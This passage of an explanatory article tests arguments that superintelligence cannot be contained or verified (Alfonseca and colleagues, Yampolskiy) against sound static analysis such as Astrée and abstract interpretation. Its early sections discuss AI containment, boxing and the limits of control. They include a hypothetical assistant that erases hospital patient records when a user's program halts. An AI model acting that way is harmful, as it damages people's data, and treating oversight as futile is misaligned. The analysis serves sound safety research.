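# Can superintelligence be proved safe? Containment impossibility arguments tested against sound static analysis

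## What does it mean to prove that a program is safe?

In computer science, program verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as it should every time it runs. Engineers use it for software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls. Writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than the best human minds, could be proved safe in the same way. Several have answered that it could not, even in principle. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm humans.

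Yet airliners already fly with software that another program has checked. In November 2003, the static analyzer Astrée automatically proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 has no run-time errors, according to the tool's project page, École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. A run-time error is an operation, such as a division by zero or an out-of-bounds memory access, that makes a program's later behaviour undefined or unintended.

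The Astrée team accepts the mathematics behind the pessimistic argument. It states on its page that no mechanical method can always answer truthfully whether a program is free of run-time errors, and it credits this result to the logicians of the 1930s. The team built a working verifier starting from the same theorem that other researchers took as the reason verification must fail for advanced AI. Whether the two groups actually disagree depends on what "property", "safe", "prove" and "contain" mean.

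### Runs, properties and specifications

A program is a finite text in some programming language. A run is what happens when a computer executes that text on a particular input. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard formal definitions. A state is a snapshot of everything the program keeps track of, and a run is an infinite sequence of states, each reached from the previous one in a single step. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of runs, and a program satisfies the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set.

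A safety property is a statement that some specified bad event never happens in any run. Alpern and Schneider's formal version is that P is a safety property if, whenever a run σ lies outside P, some finite opening stretch of σ is already beyond repair:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ. The bad event therefore happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it. "The program never divides by zero" and "two processes never use the same resource at once" are both safety properties. A liveness property instead requires that something good eventually happens, such as every request getting an answer or the program finishing. No finite stretch of a run can refute a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety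 property and a liveness property.

They also note that the two kinds need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a statement that holds every time execution reaches a given point in the program, and shows that it rules out the bad event.

"Safe" has a much narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. An autopilot that never switches on satisfies nearly every safety property one could write for it. A proof also covers only what is in the specification, the precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. The A340 proof rules out overflows and bad memory accesses but does not show that the control laws fly the aircraft well. For a superintelligence, the specification would have to be something like "never harms humans", which nobody has written down as a set of runs. Alfonseca and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming, for the sake of argument,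 that someone has.

### The halting problem

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about each member of a set of inputs, such as "Is this number prime?" A decision procedure for it is an algorithm that finishes on every input and always gives the right answer. If no such algorithm exists, the problem is undecidable.

The usual example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. A short proof shows that no algorithm can do this in every case.

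Suppose a program H takes any program text and any input, always finishes, and correctly returns "halts" or "runs forever". We could then build a second program, D, that uses H. When D receives a program text p, it calls H to find out whether p halts when given p itself as input. D then loops forever if H returns "halts" and stops if H returns "runs forever". When D receives its own text, it does the opposite of what H returns for that case. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

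The proof builds D out of H, so each proposed checker fails on a program constructed from it, but a different checker may handle that program easily. The argument doesn't produce a program that no checker can analyse. For any single program and input, one of two trivial algorithms is correct: the one that always prints "halts" or the one that always prints "runs forever". Undecidability means that no single method can correctly answer every question in an infinite collection.

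The theorem also concerns idealised computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that Alan Turing's model of computation assumes unlimited memory and sets no time limit. A real computer has finite memory, so without outside input it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and loop, which makes its halting problem decidable in principle. This helps little in practice. A machine with a million two-state components has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number about 300,000 digits long, so it could run far longer than anyone could wait before repeating a state.

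Halting is a liveness property, so extending the result to safety takes one more step. Given a program P and an input x, we can write a new program that simulates P on x and divides by zero if the simulation finishes. The new program divides by zero exactly when P halts on x. A decision procedure for "never divides by zero" would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. This argument is a reduction, a mechanical translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of another, such that solving the second would solve the first. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same kind of reduction, with harm to humans in place of division by zero.

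In his 1936 paper, Turing proved that no general method can decide whether a given machine will ever print some chosen symbol, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. "Never prints a 0" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition.

### Rice's theorem and its scope

Arguments about AI safety often rely on the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice's generalisation of the halting result. In its modern form, Rice's theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated it for sets of whole numbers, each described by a program that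 lists its members.

The proof is another reduction. Suppose a program that never gives any output lacks some non-trivial property (if it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property). Because the property is non-trivial, some program B has it. To find out whether program A halts on input i, we can write a program T that first runs A on i, discards the result, and then behaves like B. If A halts on i, T computes the same function as B and so has the property. If A does not halt on i, T never outputs anything and so lacks the property. An algorithm that decided whether T has the property would therefore also decide whether A halts on i.

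People often state Rice's theorem too broadly. Alfonseca and colleagues, for instance, say it covers "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine. But "has fewer than a hundred states" is true of some machines and false of others, and anyone can decide it by counting. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. It also does not cover some properties of how a program runs, such as "stops within a thousand steps on this input", which can be decided by running the program for a thousand steps. Even "never divides by zero" is not strictly a case of Rice's theorem, because two programs can give identical outputs even though only one of them attempts a division by zero and recovers. That property is still undecidable, but the proof is the direct reduction given above.

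The theorem's other limit concerns the word "algorithm". Rice concludes that no "effective general method" exists for extracting information about a set from an arbitrary program that lists it. The paper's next sentence reads, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The theorem does not rule out a method that works on some programs, including all the programs someone cares about.

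Rice's impossibility result still holds if we consider only programs that are guaranteed to produce an answer on every input. It holds even for the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those computable using only loops whose number of passes is fixed before the loop begins. Programs without endless loops still have infinitely many possible inputs, so banning such loops does not by itself make every question about a program's outputs decidable.

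### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A static analyser is a program that examines another program's code, without running it, and reports what that program can do when run. When it checks a program for some property, it either accepts the program or raises an alarm. Since the program either has the property or lacks it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Checker accepts | Checker raises an alarm |
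|---|---|---|
| **Program satisfies the property** | Correct | False alarm (a complete checker has none) |
| **Program violates the property** | Missed error (a sound checker has none) | Correct |

A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that violates the property, and complete if it accepts every program that satisfies it. A checker that was sound, complete and certain to finish would be a decision procedure, so no checker can be all three for an undecidable property. Neither soundness nor completeness is enough on its own to make a checker useful, because a checker can be sound by rejecting every program or complete by accepting every program.

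The Astrée team gave up completeness. Their tool reports every possible run-time error, but it occasionally reports one that cannot happen. École Normale Supérieure calculates that a false-alarm rate of 1% would leave a thousand spurious warnings in a program with 100,000 operations, and engineers would have to investigate each one. That takes time, but a missed error in flight software could destroy an aircraft.

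Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that anyone deciding whether a machine is harmful must accept an error rate that may be arbitrarily small but is never zero. They do not distinguish between false alarms and missed errors, but the difference matters because a method whose only errors are false alarms would never pass a harmful machine as safe.

Different communities use the word "sound" for nearly opposite things. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, traces it to mathematical logic, where a sound system proves only valid arguments, and defines soundness in bug detection as the ability to find all errors of a certain class. Smaragdakis (2016) notes that people who analyse programs by running them call an analysis sound if it warns only of true bugs, which in the table above is a checker without false alarms. NIST, the US standards agency, has evaluated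 tools using another definition, under which every finding must be correct, whether it is "this site is buggy" or "this site is not".

In all of these usages, whatever a sound tool reports is true, but the usages differ in what the tool reports. If it reports that a program has no errors of a certain kind, soundness rules out missed errors of that kind. If it reports that a program has an error, soundness rules out false alarms. From here on, "sound" has the first meaning.

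Soundness is also relative to a model of the programming language, so a tool may be sound for some programs and not others. Smaragdakis warns that an analysis that is sound for a restricted version of a language is typically not sound for the full one. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto on static analysis, proposes the word "soundy" for tools that treat most of a language soundly but leave out certain features by design.

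### Testing some runs, proving something about all of them

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the results. A failed test proves that the program can go wrong, but passed tests don't prove that the runs nobody tried are safe. Lecture slides on testing in the University of Maryland's *Static Analysis* (2024) therefore list "No guarantees" among its drawbacks. Trying every input can also take too long. A routine that reads two 32-bit values has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A flight control program has far more possible input sequences, because it reads new values on every cycle for as long as the aircraft is in the air.

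A proof avoids checking each run separately by reasoning about many runs at once. In a small example on the Astrée page, a loop sets a variable B to record whether X equals zero, and later computes 1/X only if B is false. Testing this for every 32-bit value of X takes over four billion runs. A one-line proof covers them all. The division happens only when B is false, and B is false only when X is not zero, so the program never divides by zero. The relation between B and X is an invariant. Astrée finds it automatically, and the hard part is doing so in a program with thousands of such variables.

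Analysing a program's text without running it does not necessarily prove that the program is safe. Some static analysers check only for the most frequent or most probable errors, and École Normale Supérieure calls this "static testing".

### Confining a system and verifying it

Verifying a system means proving a property of its program, while confining it means limiting what it can affect, whatever the program does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose list of control methods Alfonseca and colleagues reproduce, calls confinement "boxing". It includes physical or informational containment, with limits on the machine's sensors and actuators. If the box is good enough, nobody has to analyse the program inside it, but the box itself has to be proved secure.

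A perfectly sealed AI is useless, and any channel to the outside is a risk. Even a system that only answers questions can try to manipulate the person reading the answers, so the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has proposed limiting a confined AI to yes-or-no answers.

Verification becomes relevant again when someone wants to release a confined machine. Alfonseca and colleagues imagine experts testing a superintelligence held in perfect confinement, and ask whether the experts could ever be certain that it was harmless. Their formal definition combines containment with verification. A machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. A sealed room that blocks everything does not meet this definition, because it also blocks harmless actions. Meeting it requires a correct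 prediction for every program and every input, which they prove is impossible.

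## How do the proofs that superintelligence cannot be contained work?

Computer scientists had used undecidability to argue about dangerous programs for decades before anyone applied it to superintelligence. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) traces this kind of argument back to Harrison and colleagues, who proved that the safety of access rights in an operating system is undecidable, and to Cohen, who proved that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a computer virus. Alfonseca and colleagues used the same approach in their theorem, which they first posted in 2016 and published in revised form in 2021.

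### Harm, Control and HaltHarm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to what it computes. They then define two functions that together would contain it:

- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D harms humans, and FALSE otherwise.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm(R, D), blocks the run if the answer is TRUE, and allows it if the answer is FALSE.

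The authors infer that Harm has to simulate R running on D in isolation and predict the consequences, because checking whether a program is harmful must not itself harm anyone. The proof doesn't use this claim, and assumes only that Harm always finishes and gives the right answer, by whatever method.

The proof uses a program called HaltHarm(T, I), which runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then runs HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms humans and takes a finite time. It is built like the earlier program that divides by zero once a simulation finishes. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no connection to the outside world, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I.

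Theorem 1 states that the harming problem, the one Harm would solve, is undecidable. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose Harm exists and gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Pick any Turing machine T and input I, and ask for Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)).
3. The answer is TRUE if T halts on I and FALSE if T runs forever.
4. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

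Harm only has to decide whether HaltHarm is harmful, so nobody has to run HaltHarm. Suppose T searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. HaltHarm is then harmful if Goldbach's conjecture is false and harmless if it is true. To be correct, Harm would have to settle the conjecture, along with every other question of the form "does this search ever succeed?"

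Harm has to handle arbitrary programs because T can be any program. HaltHarm itself is one short, fixed program that takes T as part of its input, so even a checker that only handled HaltHarm would have to give the right answer for every possible T.

Control has the same problem. It allows a run if and only if the run is harmless, so anyone with a working Control could compute Harm by checking which runs Control blocks. This step requires both directions of the "if and only if", because if Control also blocked some harmless runs, a block would no longer show that the run was harmful.

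### From arbitrary programs to a superintelligence

Theorem 1 concerns programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, which would be one particular machine, Alfonseca and colleagues rely on Assumption 2. They write that because R and the state of the world are "arbitrarily complex", R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program it receives. D must include every input that such a machine could run, and the language of R must contain at least one operation, HarmHumans(), that harms humans in a finite time.

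The first part of the assumption is easy to satisfy. The paper quotes Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, working under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. Anything that can do a patient clerk's work is therefore universal, if we ignore limits on memory. It is also easy to grant that a machine that acts on the world at all can perform the harmful operation.

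They then conclude, in Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it. The corollary holds only if it remains possible that the machine will make a harmful act depend on the outcome of an arbitrary computation, as HaltHarm does. The assumption covers only what the machine is able to do, not whether it ever acts this way.

### What the authors say about practice

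Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment by comparing it to the problem of identifying busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts with a blank tape, eventually halts, and leaves as many symbols on the tape as any halting machine with the same number of states can. No algorithm can decide in general whether a machine is a busy beaver. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians had identified busy beavers only for machines with fewer than five states. The best five-state machine they knew of wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. The record six-state machine wrote more than 10^18,267 symbols.

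The authors think it "reasonable to assume" that judging whether a superintelligence can harm humans is harder than this, but they do not prove it. They also report a qualification from the mathematician Tibor Radó's original proof. For any fixed number of states, some algorithm settles the question, but its complexity must grow without bound as the number of states grows.

They describe formal verification as a fruitful field that grew out of reduced versions of undecidable problems, and they mention its use in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. But they say its techniques work only on "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs". A superintelligence, they argue, would use a Turing-complete language (one in which a programmer can write any computable function), have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. They consider this unavoidable if the machine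 is to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and they call the existing techniques "unusable at this grand scale". They give no example of a verifier failing on a large program, and argue instead that a superintelligence could not serve its purpose under the restrictions these techniques require.

The 2021 version concedes, as the 2016 version did not, that people make progress on other incomputable problems, including the verification of source code, by accepting approximate solutions. It allows for a small but positive error rate as the best case. Both versions observe that billions of programs already run without any formal guarantee. Nobody has proved that opening a smartphone app will not set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, and people use their phones anyway. The paper calls this "practical safety" and says it is not obvious that anyone can assume it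 for a superintelligence.

The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, overstates the result when it announces that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". Corollary 3 shows only that no single algorithm can be right in every case, and the release gives this narrower version further down. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the paper, explains in the release that people watching a containment algorithm would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. This fairly describes a checker that works by simulation, because a simulation of a program that never halts never ends, but the theorem covers checkers of every design.

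### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy reaches broader conclusions, mostly with different arguments. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), he argues that nobody can verify anything with complete certainty, whether a mathematical proof, a piece of software or the behaviour of an intelligent agent. His main argument is a regress. A proof is only as trustworthy as its checker. If the checker is a program, something or someone has to check that program, then check the second checker, and so on. The chain typically ends with a human whose own workings nobody can verify. Further checking raises confidence but never to 100%. This argument does not rely on undecidability, and it applies equally to a program that checks simple arithmetic.

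Yampolskiy extends the regress to AI because an AI can itself serve as a verifier. He also proposes that capability and control trade off against each other, like position and momentum in quantum mechanics. On this view, the more generally intelligent a system is, the less likely anyone is to be able to predict, control or verify it. He does not derive this trade-off, but he quotes Gerwin Klein, a formal methods researcher, who argues that if you want a system whose behaviour is truly unexpected, you cannot verify that it is safe, because you don't know what it will do. Yampolskiy grants that probabilistic checking should give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". He adds in his acknowledgements that his own argument is also subject to unverifiability, so it is not guaranteed to be correct, "but probably is".

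Yampolskiy (2020) goes further in *On Controllability of AI* and claims that no safe design for a superintelligence exists. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because it believes the passenger could use a workout.

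His proof against explicit control uses a paradox in which the machine is ordered to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. Delegated control fails in his view because the human is no longer in charge. He treats the other two kinds as compromises between these extremes, and argues that they trade safety against control and guarantee neither. He then adds a second regress, in which whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is, and so needs a controller of its own.

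Yampolskiy also considers an objection to using Rice's theorem. He notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs". The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that engineers don't have to control an arbitrary machine, as if it had come from outer space, because they can design a particular one to be safe. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but doubts that it will help. A leading machine learning conference draws some 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, so he estimates that safety-minded researchers make up about 1% of the field. Even if they were ten times as productive as their colleagues, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI. In the other 91% of cases, he argues, the world would face what amounts to an arbitrary program. These figures are guesses based on conference attendance, and they address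 who will build the machine, not what someone could prove about a machine designed to be provable.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey these claims alongside dozens of others and rate how well each one is proved.

| Result | Claim | Brcic and Yampolskiy's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontainability | Nobody can reliably prevent a superintelligence from doing harm by recognising its intent ahead of time | Proved; a corollary of Rice's theorem |
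| Unverifiability | There are fundamental limits on verifying proofs, software and intelligent agents | Proved; a corollary of Rice's theorem |
| Unpredictability | Nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even knowing its goals | Not rigorously proved; the meaning of "superhuman" is unclear |
| Uncontrollability | Humanity cannot remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence | Not rigorously proved; holds under degenerate conditions |

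These results are only loosely corollaries of Rice's theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result by a direct reduction from the halting problem. They use Rice's theorem for a side result, that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program is superintelligent, so people might not know when such a machine had arrived. Yampolskiy's 2016 paper lists Rice's theorem among further obstacles but relies mainly on the regress.

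Brcic and Yampolskiy point out in their survey that the paradox in the "Disobey!" argument would also show that nobody can explicitly control another human being, or even themselves. They conclude overall that such deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of safety, but that probabilistic guarantees are still attainable.

### Why generality looks like the obstacle

The pessimists' best argument is that the abilities that would make a general AI useful also put it beyond what a universal checker can verify. This argument does not depend on the details of any one proof.

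A fairly ordinary assistant could come close to meeting Assumption 2, even if its designers built nothing malicious into it. Suppose an AI assistant runs any program its user supplies and can also delete files. Someone at a hospital asks it to run a program and erase the patient records when the program finishes. An assistant that obeys behaves like HaltHarm. Whether it causes harm depends on whether the program halts, and no algorithm can determine that for every program a user might supply.

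They could take those abilities away, but they would lose much of what they wanted the assistant for. Yampolskiy writes that "unrestricted intelligence can't be controlled and restricted intelligence can't outperform". He agrees that narrow systems can be safe. His example is a tic-tac-toe program, which people can verify completely from its source code, but playing tic-tac-toe doesn't require superintelligence.

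A more intelligent checker would not escape Theorem 1 either, because a superintelligence that judged other AIs would still be a program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a paper on gatekeeping AI agents, considers a checker with access to an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program halts. That checker could decide many things that no real computer can, but it could not decide which machines with the same oracle halt.

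The most ambitious recent version of the argument is the "Expressivity Invariant" in Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). Gumbau Mezquita argues that any system expressive enough to count as a general AI is too expressive for an algorithm to certify, and that the same is true of any verifier capable of auditing it. Having a second AI supervise the first, and a third supervise the second, would therefore only repeat the problem with each new supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property of a self-rewriting system will survive the next rewrite. The paper concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, which by the paper's definition is no longer general.

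Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can certify one fixed, finite system at one moment. The paper's result for fixed systems rules out a verifier that is at once sound, complete and tractable (fast enough to use). The paper does not claim that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

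## How can an analyser cover every run of a program without running it?

Astrée, the analyser that checked the A340's flight software, uses abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. Such an analyser works through a program much as a computer would, but it uses descriptions of sets of values, such as "between 0 and 10", instead of single values. Each step accounts for every value that fits the description, so a finite amount of work can cover infinitely many runs.

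The rule of signs taught in school is a small example of this. It says that a negative number times a negative number is positive, whatever the two numbers are. Miné (2017), in *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation*, applies the idea to a short function that divides A by B through repeated subtraction. A variable R starts out equal to A, and a loop subtracts B from R for as long as R ≥ B, adding 1 to a counter Q each time. If A and B are never negative, reasoning about signs shows that Q is never negative, for all such A and B at once. It can't show the same for R, because subtracting one non-negative number from another can give any sign. R is in fact never negative, since the loop subtracts B only when R is at least as large, but an analysis that tracks only the sign of each variable can't record that comparison.

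### Reachable states as a fixed point

Here is a short program in which x is an integer:

```
x = 0;
while (x < 100) x = x + 3;
y = 1 / (x - 101);
```

The program has only one run. The variable x takes the values 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 99 and then 102, the loop ends, and y becomes 1. The program never divides by zero. An analyser needs a method of proving this that would also work if the loop ran a billion times, or if x started from a sensor reading.

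Let X be the set of all values that x can have when execution reaches the loop test. Each of these values is either the starting value 0 or 3 more than a value below 100 that x had at the previous test. So X has to satisfy

X = {0} ∪ {v + 3 : v ∈ X and v < 100}

We write F(X) for the right-hand side. A fixed point of F is a set that F returns unchanged. The set {0, 3, 6, …, 99, 102} is one, but so is the set of all integers up to 102. In the larger set, 5 belongs because 2 does, 2 belongs because −1 does, and so on forever, without reaching the start of a run. The values that x can take form the least fixed point, which every other fixed point contains.

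*Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* (Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues) defines the reachable states of any program in the same way. Here F(X) consists of the initial states and every state the program can reach in one step from a state in X. Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, builds up the least fixed point. This takes 35 rounds in the example, one for each value, but it can take infinitely many for other programs.

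A theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski offers a way around this. Call a set X closed if F(X) ⊆ X, which means that X contains the initial states and that no single step leads out of it. Adding states to X never removes any from F(X), so Tarski's theorem implies that every closed set contains the least fixed point, and therefore all the reachable states and possibly some others. Finding the best invariant is undecidable (Miné, 2024, *Non-Relational Numerical Abstract Domains*), so an analyser looks for a closed set that it can compute.

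### Descriptions and the sets they stand for

An abstract domain is a family of descriptions together with operations for computing on them. In the interval domain, the description of a variable is a pair of bounds, either of which may be infinite, or a special mark for "no value at all". Two maps connect the descriptions to sets of values:

- The concretisation map γ takes a description to the set of all values that fit it, so γ([0, 2]) = {0, 1, 2}.
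- The abstraction map α takes a set to the most precise description that covers it, so α({0, 2}) = [0, 2].

Going from {0, 2} to [0, 2] and back adds the value 1. The round trip can add values but never removes any. The formal requirement, called a Galois connection, is that S ⊆ γ(a) holds exactly when α(S) is at least as precise as a. Some useful domains have no such α. For example, a disc has no tightest polygon around it, because one can always trim another corner. Designers of those domains use γ alone, which is enough to prove soundness.

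For every operation f in the programming language, the designer supplies an operation f♯ on descriptions. It has to meet one condition:

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)) for every description a

Applying the real operation to any value that a describes must give a result that fits the description f♯ computes from a. For addition, the interval version is [p, q] + [r, s] = [p + r, q + s]. For the test x < 100, the analyser lowers the upper bound of x to 99 if it was higher. Where two paths through the program meet, it takes the smallest interval that covers both, so [0, 0] and [3, 3] become [0, 3].

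The condition forbids leaving out a value but allows any number of extra ones. Miné notes that an analyser can always ignore a test, or discard all information about a variable when the program assigns to it, and still be sound. If the designer models a language feature crudely, the analysis becomes less precise but stays sound.

This freedom also lets the analyser treat a sensor reading as any value in the sensor's range. It can treat a call to the sine function as any number between −1 and 1, without computing the sine. As long as those ranges are right, the analysis covers every input the program could receive.

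### Why it is enough to check one operation at a time

Suppose a program applies f and then g, and that f♯ and g♯ both meet the condition. Starting from the values that a describes, we get

g(f(γ(a))) ⊆ g(γ(f♯(a))) ⊆ γ(g♯(f♯(a)))

The first inclusion holds because f♯ meets the condition and g never returns fewer results when given more values. The second holds because g♯ meets the condition. By repeating this argument, a designer can combine the small operations into a single F♯ that meets the condition for the whole program's F.

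Loops need one more step. Suppose the analyser finds a description a for which F♯(a) is at least as precise as a. Then

F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)) ⊆ γ(a)

This makes γ(a) a closed set, so it contains every reachable state. The same result follows directly by induction on the length of a run, since every run starts inside γ(a) and no step leads out of it. If γ(a) contains no state in which the program is about to divide by zero, then no run divides by zero.

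The proof doesn't depend on how the analyser found a. The analyser could even guess a, as long as it then checks that F♯(a) is at least as precise as a.

An analyser's soundness proof depends on an accurate mathematical account of what each instruction does. Bertrane and colleagues note that theorem provers can check such a proof. Yampolskiy's regress of checkers still continues, because the theorem prover would then need checking too.

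Unlike soundness, precision doesn't carry over from an analysis's individual operations to their combination. Miné gives the example of doubling a number and then keeping the result only if it is at most 1. If the number is 0 or 1, doubling gives 0 or 2, and only 0 is kept. An interval analysis turns [0, 1] into [0, 2] and then cuts this down to [0, 1], which wrongly includes 1. Each operation is as precise as intervals allow, but their combination is not. Small losses like this build up over a long program and are one source of false alarms.

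### The loop, worked in intervals

In the interval domain, the equation for the loop becomes

F♯(X) = [0, 0] ⊔ ((X ⊓ [−∞, 99]) + [3, 3])

where ⊓ keeps the overlap of two intervals and ⊔ takes the smallest interval that covers both. Plain repetition gives [0, 0], [0, 3], [0, 6] and so on, and again takes 35 rounds to reach [0, 102]. If the loop test were x < 1,000,000,000, it would take more than 300 million rounds, and if the loop had no test at all, it would never finish.

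The Cousots solved this with an operation called widening, which combines the current description with the newly computed one. Its result must cover both, and any sequence of descriptions built with it must stop changing after finitely many steps. If a bound has moved outwards, the usual widening for intervals replaces it with infinity. Otherwise, it keeps the bound.

Once the analysis has stabilised, a second operation, narrowing, recovers some of the lost precision. The analyser applies F♯ again and uses the result to replace only the infinite bounds.

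| Round | F♯ of the current interval | Operation | New interval for x at the loop test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | Widening | [0, 0] |
| 2 | [0, 3] | Widening | [0, ∞) |
| 3 | [0, 102] | Widening | [0, ∞), no change |
| 4 | [0, 102] | Narrowing | [0, 102] |
| 5 | [0, 102] | Narrowing | [0, 102], no change |

The upper bound moves from 0 to 3 in round 2, so widening sets it to infinity. In round 3, F♯ returns an interval inside the current one, which shows that [0, ∞) describes a closed set and is therefore sound. Narrowing is also sound, because F returns the set of reachable states unchanged, so applying F to any set that contains them gives another set that contains them.

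When the loop ends, x is at least 100, so the analyser cuts [0, 102] down to [100, 102]. The divisor x − 101 then lies in [−1, 1], which contains zero, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. This is a false alarm, because x is 102 at that point. It occurs because an interval has no gaps, so any interval containing 0 and 102 must also include 100 and 101. Widening did not cause the false alarm, since narrowing had already recovered [0, 102], the tightest possible interval.

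### What widening guarantees and what it costs

Widening makes the analysis finish because each bound can move only once, after which it is infinite. A thousand variables have two thousand bounds, so after the first round the description at a loop can change at most two thousand times. This limit holds however long the loop would run, even if it never ends. For a program with many loops, some inside others, Miné proves that the whole analysis stops as long as the analyser applies widening at least once on every cycle through the program.

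Narrowing can't always recover the precision that widening loses. Miné describes an endless loop in which a counter sometimes goes up by 1 and returns to 0 whenever it passes 40. The counter's real range at the start of each iteration is [0, 40], but widening gives [0, ∞). Narrowing doesn't improve this, because the iterations that leave the counter unchanged carry the whole interval [0, ∞) back to the start of the loop.

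One remedy is to give the analyser a list of thresholds, such as 100 and 1,000, to try before infinity. It then finds the range [0, 100], which is too loose to prove that the counter never exceeds 40 but does prove that it never overflows. Because the list is finite, each bound can still change only a finite number of times. The method fails if none of the thresholds is a bound preserved by every pass through the loop.

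Widening can even make a richer domain give a less precise result than a poorer one. In another of Miné's examples, a loop counts down from 40 and stops at exactly 0. Intervals can express "at least 0", but the lower bound moves from 40 to 39 on the first turn, so widening sends it to −∞. A sign analysis, which has only a few possible descriptions, finds that the counter is never negative. An interval widening that tries 0 before −∞ fixes this case.

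Analysts could avoid widening by using a domain with finitely many descriptions, since a growing sequence in such a domain has to stop. Bertrane and colleagues don't want to do this because a finite domain would be less precise. For example, a family of programs might count x up from 0 while x ≤ n, with a different constant n in each program. An interval analysis finds that x lies in [0, n] inside the loop, whatever n is. A finite domain contains only finitely many intervals, so it gives the exact answer for only finitely many of these programs.

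### Combining domains

The false alarm in the example disappears if the analyser also records that x is a multiple of 3. The congruence domain, which Philippe Granger introduced in 1989, describes a variable by a step and an offset, so 3ℤ + 1 means the numbers …, −2, 1, 4, 7, …. At the loop test, x is first 0. After one turn it is 0 or 3, and the tightest description that covers both is 3ℤ, the multiples of 3. Adding 3 to a multiple of 3 gives another multiple of 3, so the analysis is finished. It needs no widening, because the step can change only to one of its own divisors, and a positive number has finitely many divisors.

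At the end of the loop, the analyser therefore has two descriptions of x, that it lies in [100, 102] and that it is a multiple of 3. Moving each bound inward to the nearest multiple of 3 leaves only 102, so the divisor is exactly 1 and the analyser raises no alarm.

The congruence domain could have dealt with this particular division by itself, since 101 is not a multiple of 3. Exchanging information matters more when neither domain is enough alone. Suppose the last line were y = 1/((x − 99)(x − 101)):

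- With intervals, x − 99 lies in [1, 3] and x − 101 in [−1, 1], so their product lies in [−3, 3] and could be zero.
- With congruences, x − 99 is a multiple of 3, so it could be zero, and then the product would be zero as well.
- If the two domains share what they have before the multiplication, x is 102 and the product is 3.

Running the two analyses separately and comparing their answers at the end would leave the alarm in place. A reduced product combines them by sharing information at each operation. Bertrane and colleagues point out that sharing early also helps with loops, since a tighter interval may make a widening unnecessary. However, Miné advises against sharing straight after a widening, because tightening a description there may stop the analysis from finishing.

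### Relations between variables

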